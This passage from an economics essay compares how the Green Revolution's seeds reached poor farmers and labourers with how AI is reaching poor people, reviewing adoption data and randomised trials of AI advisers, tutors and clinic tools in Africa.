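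Osmani works out how fast output has to grow before labourers benefit. The demand for labour must grow faster than the supply:

e_d × f > e_s × p

Here f is the growth rate of farm output and p is the growth rate of the population. The term e_d is the percentage by which demand for labour rises when output rises by 1%, and e_s is the percentage by which the supply of labour rises when the population rises by 1%. Osmani puts e_d well below 1, because farmers can grow 1% more without hiring 1% more labour. He puts e_s above 1, because small farmers whose plots are shrinking also start looking for paid work.

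Suppose each 1% rise in output raises the demand for labour by 0.5%, and each 1% rise in population raises the supply of labour by 1.2%. If the population grows by 2% a year, output has to grow by more than 4.8% a year before labourers gain anything. If output grew by 4%, food per person would rise every year, but labourers would still be in a weaker position. In Bangladesh, from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, the new varieties raised the demand for hired labour by nearly 15%, while the number of households living on wages rose by 60%.

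Lipton and Longhurst also worry that employers can cut wages when food gets cheaper, and so keep the labourers' gain. Osmani rejects their reasoning. In the figures he cites, real farm wages rose in several parts of India between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s and fell in none. So employers cannot have taken the whole gain, although they may have taken some of it.

### Where landlords were strong

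Kerr and Kolavalli conclude that the same seeds could help poor farmers as much as rich ones in one place and almost only rich farmers in another. The gains tended to be shared more equally where land and income were already fairly evenly distributed, and where roads, markets and government services worked well.

*Technological Change, Inequality, and Social Unrest* compares the spread of the new crop varieties across Indian districts with police figures for dacoity, or armed robbery by gangs, a crime that historians of the countryside have associated with class conflict. Dacoity rose as the seeds spread, mainly in districts where the British had relied on zamindars, landlords who collected rent from villagers and paid tax to the colonial government. The study suggests that less of the gain in farm productivity reached wages in those districts.

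Following the same districts over time controls for many of the fixed differences between them, but police figures also depend on how many crimes people report and how carefully officers record them. Richer farms are also more tempting to rob, whatever happens to wages. That is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern because districts with and without zamindars differed, but direct evidence on labourers' earnings in those districts would strengthen the argument.

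### Regions without water

In the early years, where a farmer lived mattered more than the size of his farm. The first varieties did best on irrigated land, and a loan could not solve that problem for a farmer on a dry hillside. In 1985, Lipton and Longhurst thought that most poor farmers in South Asia and Africa still farmed outside the areas that had the new varieties, and that they had probably lost as producers because prices fell while their costs did not.

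In Colombia, the new rice suited irrigated land. The studies that Renkow reviews found that it benefited consumers, especially poor ones, and the farmers who adopted it, while farmers who grew rice for sale without irrigation lost income. Osmani doubts that many poor farmers in South Asia suffered in this way, since nearly all of them bought more food than they sold. These views differ less than they seem to, because the losers in dry regions were farmers with some grain to sell, and they were not always the poorest people there.

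Labourers from dry regions could move to where the work was. Suppose a day's work pays 10 everywhere, and then the new seeds raise the wage in an irrigated district to 14. Workers from a dry district move in, which lowers the wage in the irrigated district and raises it in the dry one, where fewer workers remain, until both pay about 12. Something like this happened when workers from Bihar and eastern Uttar Pradesh went to Punjab, and it narrowed the wage gap between Indian regions.

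Renkow cites similar research on the Philippines and several other Asian countries, some of which the economists Cristina David and Keijiro Otsuka later collected in a book. They found that migration had spread much of the benefit to labourers in places where the new rice grew poorly. But moving costs money, and it doesn't help people who are too old or ill to go.

The gap between irrigated and rain-fed land also narrowed as breeders produced hardier varieties. Kerr and Kolavalli report that Indian farmers adopted improved varieties on more rain-fed land in the 1980s than the Green Revolution had covered on irrigated land in the 1960s. Farmers in those rain-fed areas had waited up to twenty years for suitable varieties.

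### Africa's long wait

African farmers waited longer still for suitable crop varieties. Rice that thrives in the Philippines may fail in Nigeria, where soils, pests and diseases are different, so breeders have to cross improved plants with local ones and test the results there. Evenson and Gollin think crop programmes in sub-Saharan Africa tried to skip this step in the 1960s and 1970s by bringing in varieties from Asia and Latin America, many of which did badly. Suitable varieties of several staple crops arrived only in the 1980s, after breeders had begun working with African plants. By the late 1990s, modern varieties covered roughly a quarter of the region's crop area, compared with about four fifths in Asia.

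Delays in crop breeding are hard to make up because each generation of seed builds on the one before. Gollin and colleagues estimate that even a ten-year delay to the whole Green Revolution would have left developing countries much poorer in 2010.

Kenya's experience supports the idea that Africa lacked local breeding. Kenya's own maize breeders released hybrids from 1964, and Ruttan lists Kenyan maize among the crops that small farmers adopted about as readily as large ones. But breeding cannot explain the whole delay in Africa's Green Revolution. By 1970, Asian farmers were irrigating about a quarter of their land, while African farmers irrigated only a few per cent of theirs. Fertiliser also cost more in much of Africa, where roads were poor and distances long. Better seed would have helped African farmers earlier, though probably not as much as it helped farmers in Punjab.

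Cheap grain from abroad eased hunger in African towns, but it may also have done harm. Huang's *Agricultural Productivity and Income Divergence* compares 78 developing countries and concludes that the grain imports that followed the new crops substantially harmed the countries less suited to growing them. These countries had more children per family and invested less in education and physical capital. The countries best suited to the new crops were mostly in Asia, where economies had other reasons to grow quickly, so the harm may be smaller than this comparison implies.

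### Who became poorer

Colombia's dry-land rice growers are the clearest case of people made poorer by the new seeds themselves. Farmers elsewhere who sold grain but didn't have the new varieties were in the same position. In some places, large farmers pumped so much groundwater that small farmers nearby lost their share, although Osmani found only scattered reports of this. Evicted tenants and labourers replaced by tractors also suffered absolute losses, but land laws and tractor subsidies caused more of that harm than the seeds did.

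Small farmers in irrigated areas mostly gained, though often later and less than large farmers. *Green Revolution and Redistribution of Rural Incomes* (Chaudhry, 1982) even found that in Pakistan the gaps between small and large farms and between poorer and richer regions had narrowed, but a reply in the same journal criticized both its data and its methods.

Labourers are the hardest group to classify as gainers or losers. Many earned about the same real wage in 1980 as in 1965, while their employers grew richer from the new seeds. Economists count these labourers as gainers because their wages would probably have fallen without the extra work the seeds created, but no one can observe what their wages would have been.

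The wider fall in poverty was also slow to appear, at least in the data. Osmani saw no sign of it in South Asia as a whole until the beginning of the 1980s, more than a decade after the seeds arrived. Hazell (2003) dates the fall in India earlier, reporting that between 50 and 65% of the rural population was poor before the mid-1960s and that the share then fell steadily to about a third by 1993.

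## Is AI reaching poor people?

African farmers had to wait until the 1980s for good modern varieties of several staple crops, long after modern wheat and rice had spread across Asia. AI has spread much faster. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States. Within six months, half came from middle-income countries. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* contrasts this with the steam engine, which lower-income countries adopted about 80 years after high-income ones, electricity (about 40 years), and computers and the internet (about 20).

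Middle-income countries account for half the traffic but about three quarters of the world's people, so their use per person is below the world average. Still, AI has spread faster than earlier technologies did, which gives optimists a good reason to expect it to reach poor people sooner. They add that latecomers can skip expensive stages, as many people did when they bought a mobile phone without ever having had a landline.

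### Phones and mobile money

A landline needs a wire to every house, which much of Africa never had, but a single mobile mast can serve thousands of people. Suri and Jack (2016) report in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* that in Kenya and some other developing countries, nearly every adult had a mobile phone within 15 years of its introduction.

Phones brought banking to people without bank accounts. M-Pesa, which started in Kenya in March 2007, lets people keep money on a phone and send it by text message. Users deposit and withdraw cash through local agents. By 2016 Kenya had 110,000 of these agents and only 2,700 cash machines, and at least one person in 96% of households used mobile money.

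To find out whether M-Pesa made people better off, Suri and Jack surveyed households five times between 2008 and 2014. They compared households that gained many nearby agents between 2008 and 2010 with households that gained few, rather than users with non-users, because people who were already doing well may have signed up first. Among households headed by women, those that gained six agents within a kilometre later consumed about 18.5% more per person than those that gained none. Their rate of extreme poverty was also about 9 percentage points lower, in a sample where 43% of people were extremely poor. Scaled up to the whole country, the estimates imply that M-Pesa lifted 194,000 households, about 2% of all Kenyan households, out of extreme poverty.

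That total is an extrapolation from about 1,600 households. The researchers stopped surveying Nairobi after 2011, and elsewhere they lost 35% of the original households over six years. The results were also weaker for households headed by men, which consumed slightly more where agents had opened but had not increased their consumption faster. *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, a commentary on the research, advises caution because the places where agents opened were not chosen at random. Suri and Jack did check that places that later gained many agents had not been richer beforehand. M-Pesa probably did reduce poverty, but the number of households it lifted out of poverty could be well above or below 194,000.

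M-Pesa helped partly by making transfers easier, so relatives elsewhere could send money at once when someone fell ill or lost income. It also helped women save and move from farming into business. In Sen's terms, M-Pesa increased what a household could obtain in a bad month, even if it owned no more than before.

### Earlier arrival, thinner use

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) offers a reason for caution. It examines how 25 technologies, from spinning machines to the internet, spread through 139 countries over two centuries. Use of a new technology usually follows a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. Countries differ in when the curve starts, which is the adoption lag, and in how high it runs once the technology has arrived, which is the intensity of use. The paper measures use relative to the size of each economy, so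 a country does not score low just because it is poor.

New technologies now spread between countries much faster than they used to. Spinning machines took an average of 130 years after their invention to reach a country, mobile phones took 14, and the internet took 6. Mobile phones and the internet each reached poor countries within a few years of reaching rich ones (Comin, 2016).

The gap in how intensively Western and non-Western countries use new technologies has grown. Non-Western countries used spinning machines about 83% as intensively as Western countries did, but used the internet only about 47% as intensively. On average, non-Western countries' use of a technology relative to the West was about 40% lower than for one invented a century earlier.

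Technologies can reach poor countries sooner even as the gap in use widens, because a technology counts as having arrived once anyone there uses it. Suppose a spinning machine reaches a poor country 100 years late, but firms there then use it 80% as heavily as firms in rich countries. Suppose a chatbot reaches the same country after one year, but people there use it only 20% as heavily as people in rich countries. The delay has shrunk by 99 years, while the shortfall in use has grown from 20% to 80%.

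Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in how technology spread account for about three quarters of that increase. The late arrival of new technologies mattered most in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use of them after they arrived mattered most in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why poor countries used new technologies less.

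The trend in intensity is also weak, since a technology's date of invention explains only about a tenth of the variation in how intensively non-Western countries use it. Mobile phones reached a relative intensity of about 48%, compared with 34% for the landlines they replaced. AI could also do better than average, but its early arrival is not evidence that it will.

### Who uses AI now

In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. The World Bank took these figures from website traffic data, which miss most use in China and can count someone with two devices twice. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries use the internet, so fewer than one in 500 people there used ChatGPT.

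Those figures are twenty months old. Microsoft publishes newer and broader estimates of the share of working-age people who use any generative AI product, meaning one that produces text, images or code. Its figures for late 2025 come from *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and those for early 2026 from *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). The latest come from a Chinese news report on Microsoft's September release, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

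| | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's share divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries as widening, and in percentage points it is. But the ratio has hardly changed, because use has been growing at nearly the same rate in both groups. Poorer countries are not catching up on either measure.

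Averages for the Global South combine many middle-income countries with the very poorest, and Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* put use below 10% in some of the least developed countries. Microsoft also counts a student who asks one question the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day, so its figures show how many people have started using AI but very little about how much they use it.

Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring intensity because they count how much people use its Claude models. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for its population, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. The average person in Singapore therefore used it about 23 times as much as the average Nigerian. Anthropic also found that a country with 1% higher GDP per head than another tended to have 0.7% more use per person. At that rate, a country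 with ten times the GDP per head would use Claude about five times as much per person.

Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed Anthropic's data and found that income does not explain the differences in AI adoption among middle-income countries. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that these countries need not get richer before their people use more AI, but the gap between them and rich countries remains. The data also cover only Claude, and people in poorer countries may prefer free or cheaper rivals.

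These figures compare countries, so they cannot show directly whether poor people within a country use AI. Indirect evidence suggests that few do. Anthropic (2026) found that the share of Claude use devoted to coursework was highest in the countries with the lowest GDP per head. Many users there are presumably students, who are better educated than most people around them. In developing economies, nearly all the value of the working time AI saves comes from a small group of professional jobs.

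Businesses in poorer countries also use AI less than those in the United States. The World Bank surveyed firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and found that about 20% had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States. For more demanding uses, such as AI agents or automated workflows, the figures were 10% and 24%. Even among Nigerian firms that keep their records mainly by hand, 21% used AI in some form.

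The survey covered only registered firms with at least five workers in middle-income countries. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, more than half of workers are self-employed. The survey missed people such as roadside tomato sellers, who are much more likely to be poor than people who work for registered firms.

### What AI needs in order to be useful

The World Bank is optimistic all the same. Poor countries have too few doctors, agricultural advisers and engineers, and training more takes a generation. AI could supply some of this expertise much sooner. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) suggests that developing countries could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided governments act quickly to improve power, connectivity, skills and institutions.

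The UN Development Programme is more pessimistic. Its December 2025 report on Asia and the Pacific, *The Next Great Divergence*, warns that without deliberate policy AI could reverse the long narrowing of gaps between countries. The two organisations agree about most of the obstacles and differ mainly in emphasis. The UNDP stresses what will happen if governments do not remove the obstacles, while the other organisation stresses what AI could do if they did.

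The obstacles are large, as the World Bank's own figures show.

| | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People with electricity, 2023 | Less than half | Nearly all |
| People who use the internet, 2024 | About a quarter | 93% |
| Adults who own a mobile phone, 2024 | 63% | 95% |
| Price of a typical smartphone | About 60% of a month's income | About 4% |
| Price of a basic fixed broadband subscription | 29% of a month's income | About 1% |

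Low literacy is another obstacle. In sub-Saharan Africa, 89% of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text, so a written answer from a chatbot would be of little use to them. Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI.

People in poor countries also have fewer jobs in which AI can do much. According to the World Bank, generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and could assist with another 16.2%. In high-income countries it could automate 14.2%. This difference protects poor countries from sudden job losses, but it also limits what they can gain, because a chatbot can help with few of a farm labourer's tasks. The difference in jobs explains only part of the gap in use. An internet user in a high-income country is 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, while jobs there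 are only about three times as exposed to AI. Much of the rest is probably because people in poor countries lack other things they need to use AI well, including relevant skills and tools that work in their languages.

AI also has to work in a language people speak. Developers train models mostly on text from the internet, where English dominates. Hausa, which 94 million people speak in Nigeria, has little digital text, while Catalan and Finnish have plenty. The World Bank reports that ChatGPT recognised only 10 to 20% of sentences in Hausa. In tests, several large models were about 45 percentage points less accurate in 16 African languages than in English and French. The newest models probably do better, since models improve quickly. But language seems to affect how much people use AI. Microsoft found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where languages with little digital text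 dominate, even after allowing for income and internet access.

Even where language is not a barrier, AI can work less well in places that its training data doesn't cover. Researchers linked to the University of Oxford used British hospital records to build a model for triaging patients with suspected COVID-19. It was much less accurate for patients in Viet Nam, whose ages and illnesses were different. In Thai clinics, a Google tool that checks eye photographs for damage from diabetes rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' pictures because the lighting was poorer than in the pictures used to train it.

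### Will the missing pieces follow?

Optimists can reply that a useful technology brings in its own complements. Kenya's network of mobile-money agents grew to 110,000 after M-Pesa started because shopkeepers could earn commission by becoming agents. The new seeds gave farmers in Punjab a reason to buy fertiliser and sink wells. If AI is valuable enough, phone companies will extend their networks and developers will add languages. In early 2026 Microsoft reported faster adoption in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, partly because models had got better at Asian languages.

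Policy can help AI reach poor people sooner. The World Bank reports that purchases of mobile phones in Kenya more than tripled after the government removed a 16% tax on them. Developers can also build AI for people who cannot read or who lack a smartphone or internet connection, such as an adviser that answers voice calls on a basic phone.

The reply is weaker for people with very little money. Companies can earn much less from AI that works well in Chichewa, which is spoken in Malawi, than from AI that works well in Korean or Japanese. Sen's grain merchants likewise did not send food to districts where nobody could afford it. Some complements are also much cheaper than others. A shopkeeper can become a mobile-money agent with a phone and some cash, but building a power grid or a school system costs far more. Electricity has been extremely useful for more than a century, yet most people in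 low-income countries still do not have it.

Governments could pay for what private companies will not, as the American government did for rural power lines. But the World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* called for many of the same foundations a decade ago. By mid-2026 only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had published a national AI strategy. This is weak evidence about what governments will do, because a strategy is only a document, but it gives little reason to hope that they will act quickly.

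### How AI compares with the new seeds

The Green Revolution reached hundreds of millions of poor people, even though many of them lacked credit, schooling and political influence. AI shares some of the features that allowed the Green Revolution's new seeds to reach them, but it differs in who owns it and how it affects demand for labour.

Ownership is a reason to expect AI to reach poor people less easily than modern crop varieties did. Most of those varieties came from public programmes, with private firms breeding under 5%, and farmers could save the seed. The most capable AI models belong to private companies that need paying customers. The World Bank expects five American technology companies to spend about $775 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than the annual output of Argentina. No poor country can match that, so most will depend on companies that can raise prices or withdraw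 a service. The nearest equivalent to saved seed is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, keep and adapt. Several of these are very good, but the share of notable new models that developers release openly has been falling since 2020.

The low cost of using AI is a reason for optimism. Building a leading model is extremely expensive, but asking it a question costs almost nothing, and many chatbots have free versions. A farmer also risks less by trying an AI adviser than by planting a new seed, which could lose her part of a harvest. She can ask one question about a diseased leaf and ignore the answer if it seems wrong.

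Like seed, AI can be used in small amounts, so a one-hectare farm can use it as easily as a large one. The fixed costs are in the equipment used with it. The difficult purchase for small farmers in the Green Revolution was a pump, and for poor AI users it is a smartphone. A smartphone is easier to justify, because people also use it to talk to relatives and receive money, and many already own one.

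The need for local adaptation was one reason the new seeds took so long to reach Africa. Developers who have the data can adapt an existing AI model far more quickly, because they don't have to wait for crops to grow. A group in Africa has already trained InkubaLM, a small model, in five African languages. But someone has to collect the text, pay for the work and check the results. Public institutes did much of the equivalent work for the seeds.

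AI is easier to adapt than a crop, but its mistakes are harder to see. When a seed did not suit the soil, the farmer and her neighbours could see the poor crop. An AI system can give bad medical advice in fluent Hausa, and a patient who recovers slowly may never know that the advice was wrong. This will make it harder for people to learn from their neighbours which tools to trust.

The largest difference is that the new rice needed more work per hectare than the old, which created jobs for landless labourers, while AI usually reduces the work a task requires. AI may still create jobs if lower costs bring in enough new customers, but early signs are discouraging. The World Bank reports that generative AI has cut monthly job listings in South Asia by about 20% in the white-collar occupations where it can most easily replace people.

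Few of the people who would have taken those jobs are among the very poorest, though some would have supported relatives who are. AI is unlikely to replace a landless labourer in Bihar soon, because it cannot transplant rice, but it also gives her employer no reason to hire her for more days. The new seeds could raise her income by creating extra work, even though she had no land of her own to plant them on. AI will have to help her in other ways, such as through better advice, a better clinic or school, or cheaper goods.

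## Do AI tools help poor people who get them?

Researchers have tested AI advisers, tutors and clinic tools in Kenya, Nigeria and Sierra Leone. In most of these trials, they chose at random who got the tool, so those with and without it should otherwise have been much alike. The results depend on what the researchers measured. Researchers often measure intermediate results, such as correct diagnoses or knowledge of farming, because these show up within weeks and in fairly small groups. But a correct diagnosis matters to a patient only if it helps her get better, and knowing more about farming matters to a poor family only if they end up with more food or money.

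Most of the trials also used AI models that companies have since replaced with much more capable ones, so some of the results are already out of date.

### Business advice

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues measured income directly. They followed 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs for five months and gave a randomly chosen group of them a business adviser that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They detected no average effect on revenue or profit.

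Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the AI adviser, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. If the two groups were the same size, these effects would average out to a gain of about 2.5%, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

The difference seemed to come from which advice people followed, rather than from the questions they asked or the advice they got. A chatbot might suggest, for example, that a shopkeeper advertise, stock something new or cut her prices. Lower prices could ruin a shop that already makes very little on each sale, and the owner needs some business sense to see that. A better model might make fewer bad suggestions, but this one did not replace the judgement that weaker entrepreneurs lacked.

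### Tutors and teachers

The results in schools are better. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested an after-school English programme at nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. For six weeks in 2024, pupils aged about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, while a teacher kept them on task. Pupils who won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who did not, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to ahead of about 60% of it. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in their school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's work.

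The researchers equate the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, a figure that is high partly because pupils there learn so little in an ordinary year. But the trial cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of more study, because the programme offered up to 18 hours of extra supervised English and the other pupils got no extra lessons. Only 64% of the pupils with a place and 50% of those without one took the final test. The researchers adjusted for this in two ways and still found a gain. When they left out the largest school, however, the gain in the overall score, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, fell by half.

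A newer trial in Sierra Leone avoids the problem of extra lessons. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes. From October to December 2025, half the classes used Google's Gemini in about half of their normal maths lessons, and the others carried on as usual. Teachers in both groups had the same training. The classes with Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside firm to write and run the tests. Far fewer pupils dropped out than in Benin City, and the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, lists 1,637 at the final test.

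Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. By the trial's estimates, a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while one who started the same distance below it gained only about 0.06. Stronger pupils also gained more in Benin City, as did those from better-off homes. For some of the poorest pupils, the programme was one of their first chances to use a computer.

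These trials show that pupils can learn more with AI, at least for a term, but not whether they will earn more as adults. Their earnings will depend partly on whether there are jobs that use English and maths, and many of those are office jobs that AI may replace. A chatbot can also set pupils back if they rely on it too heavily, according to a study in Türkiye cited by De Simone and colleagues.

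AI may also help pupils through their teachers. Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, studied 469 teachers in Sierra Leone who could use WhatsApp to question a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4. The median teacher used it about once a month. An average web page used about 3,000 times as much data as an average chatbot answer, which made the chatbot 87% cheaper than web search. Other teachers, who did not know where each answer came from, found errors in 10% of the chatbot's answers and 31% of the search results. This is good evidence that AI can bring cheap and fairly accurate information to people with slow connections, but the researchers did not measure whether pupils learned more.

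### Clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a private network. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Between April and July 2025, 52 clinical officers worked with an AI tool and 51 without it, and 9,691 of their patients took part. The tool, which used GPT-4o, checked the officer's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red light depending on how serious a problem it found.

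A panel of Kenyan doctors read 2,000 of the records and clearly preferred the ones from officers with AI. With AI, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher and those of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. An earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits at Penda also found fewer errors with AI.

The trial did not show that patients recovered more often when officers had AI. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. These rates are not quite comparable, because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that AI cut the odds of failure by 23%, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 45% cut to an 8%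 increase.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the 23% fall without the raw figures, which makes the result look better than it was. It also quotes one of the researchers, Bilal Mateen, who says detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. That is 14 times as many as took part.

A trial in Kano, northern Nigeria, is a reason to be cautious about the doctors' ratings. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, asked community health workers at two clinics to examine 660 patients and write a plan for each, then revise it after feedback from an AI model. A doctor also examined every patient, gave the actual treatment, and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The health workers changed what they would prescribe for 54% of patients, and in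 95% of visits they said AI had helped them give better care.

The doctors who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. They thought 64% of the original plans contained an error, and the AI feedback lowered that share by only about one percentage point. More senior doctors then read the notes for 59 patients whose plans had seemed especially harmful or had changed a lot. The table shows how both groups rated these plans before and after the AI feedback.

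| | Senior doctors reading the notes | Doctors who had seen the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Plan contained an error | 63% → 48% | 93% → 90% |
| Plan risked long-term harm | 20% → 12% | 47% → 41% |

The improvements in the right-hand column are small enough to be due to chance. The senior doctors may have been right, since much of the disagreement was about patients with high blood pressure, whose risks these doctors perhaps understood better. But the laboratory tests were not encouraging either, as AI led the health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and only one was positive. The Penda panel also worked from written records, so part of the improvement it found may have been in the notes rather than the care.

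### Farm advice and forecasts

There is less evidence on AI for farmers, but researchers have tested other kinds of farm advice for decades. Reviews of randomised trials found that agricultural extension (teaching farmers better methods) often increased farmers' knowledge and sometimes changed what they did, but had inconsistent effects on yields and profits. Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach estimated in 2019 that advice by phone had raised yields in India and sub-Saharan Africa by about 4%. AI might do better by answering each farmer's own questions, but it would have to overcome the same obstacles as earlier advice. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) lists distrust, fear of risk and badly working markets among them.

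Weather forecasts are more promising because farmers can often act on them without spending anything. A farmer who sows after the first shower may lose her seed if no more rain comes for three weeks, and she loses little by waiting. In a trial in 250 Indian villages, Fiona Burlig and colleagues found that farmers who received a forecast of a later monsoon than they had expected planted less land. AI could make such forecasts more accurate in the tropics, where they have been worse than elsewhere. Rethink Priorities reports that weather services by text message have raised yields in sub-Saharan Africa by up to 66%, though the usual gain is probably much smaller.

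### When something else is missing

Economists call the shortage that currently limits a result the binding constraint. For a clinic that treats one disease, a rough version is

patients treated = the smaller of (patients correctly diagnosed, patients the clinic has drugs for)

If a clinic has drugs for only 40 patients a month, it will still treat only 40 when AI raises the number it correctly diagnoses from 60 to 80. If it had drugs for 90, the same improvement would raise the number treated from 60 to 80.

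Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but the AI tool prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She listened and heard signs of a heart defect. A specialist confirmed it and put him on medication, and he may need surgery. The alert could help him because there was a specialist to send him to. In a district with no specialist or surgeon, his parents would have known about the defect but had little way to get it treated.

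Farmers face the same problem with credit, as many did when the new seeds arrived. A chatbot may correctly tell a farmer that spending 50 on fertiliser would add 120 to the value of her harvest, but she cannot use the advice if nobody will lend her the 50. Even with a loan, she needs a buyer for the extra grain. In *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, Björkegren doubts that even millions of data scientists could do much for smallholders, because "agriculture is constrained elsewhere".

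This explanation fits the reviews of agricultural extension, where a lack of credit or buyers often helps explain why farmers who learned more did not earn more. It fits the clinic trials less well. In Kano, the health workers' written plans hardly improved, so the problem arose before any shortage of drugs could matter.

### Where expertise is scarce

Optimists counter that where the main constraint is a shortage of expertise, a cheap substitute could do far more for the poor than for the rich. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, compared with about 3.9 in rich countries. A patient in Boston who asks an AI system about her symptoms can usually see a doctor as well, but for someone in a village without a doctor, the AI system's answer may be the only informed advice she gets.

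Agweyu and colleagues cite some support for this view. In low- and middle-income countries, 60% of the deaths that health care could have prevented are among people who had already reached the health system. Many of these people needed better care, not only easier access to it. AI could prevent only some of these deaths, because better care can require more drugs and equipment as well as better decisions.

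In a large randomised trial in Nigeria, cited by Abaluck and colleagues, adding one doctor to a public clinic significantly improved the quality of care and patients' health. AI has not matched that in a trial, but it is very cheap. The tool at Penda cost 4 cents a patient, or $40 for every 1,000. The researchers' best estimate is that it prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If that is right, each one cost about $8 to prevent, not counting computers, software and staff. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents a patient, more than the AI model cost to run.

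Cheap expertise could also make new kinds of work worthwhile, as OpenAI argues. Björkegren suggests in the essay that a small manufacturer might get designs that would once have taken a team of engineers.

In nearly all the clinics and classrooms in these trials, AI assisted a trained person who was already there. The trials therefore do not test the optimists' best case, where the alternative is no help at all. AI could matter more there, but it would also be more dangerous, because a mother alone with a phone is much less likely than a clinical officer to notice bad advice. The panel at Penda reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

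AI could also help poor people a great deal without making their countries much richer. Rethink Priorities points out that M-Pesa, a mobile money service, reduced poverty in Kenya, but that there is much weaker evidence that mobile money raised productivity across the economy.

### Beyond the trials

A national programme would face harder conditions than these trials did. Penda's clinics are urban, keep electronic records and audit their own care. The schools in Benin City all had computer labs, and monitors tracked attendance. In 2020, only 34% of Sierra Leone's secondary schools had electricity and 8% had internet access. People may also use AI less when nobody organises their use of it. In the Gemini trial, 69% of pupils in the AI classes reached the 12 hours the researchers had asked for. Google and Fab AI had expected much less, because only about 5% of people typically take up a new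 tool or programme voluntarily.

The trials also cannot show what happens to competitors. Suppose ten kiosks share a street's spending of 1,000, and one uses AI to raise its sales from 100 to 115. Unless customers spend more in total, the other nine lose 15 between them. A researcher who looked only at the first kiosk would find a 15% gain, although the street earned no more than before. The stronger Kenyan entrepreneurs may have gained by making better products or by taking customers from their neighbours, and these two routes would affect other poor people quite differently.

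It is hard to say how much better today's models would do. Agweyu and colleagues treat their result as a benchmark for one moment, not a fixed estimate of what AI can do. In Kano, the model itself was part of the problem. When the researchers gave it the doctor's description of each patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions improved only slightly. The health workers followed about a third of its suggestions and were only a little better than chance at picking the good ones. A model that made fewer bad suggestions would need less filtering, and having patients answer a model's questions directly might bring out information that a health worker had missed.

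A stronger model would not fix drug shortages, though it might help scientists invent new drugs. Rethink Priorities expects that research to concentrate on diseases whose patients can pay, unless governments or donors make it profitable for companies to work on the others.

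## Can cheaper goods make up for lost pay?

AI can change a person's pay and the prices of the things they buy, even if they never use it. Optimists such as Altman expect prices to fall so far that lower pay would matter much less. The labourer in the rice example went hungry after a pay rise because the price of rice had risen faster than his wage. Similarly, a worker whose pay falls can be better off if the prices of the things she buys fall faster.

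### One household's budget

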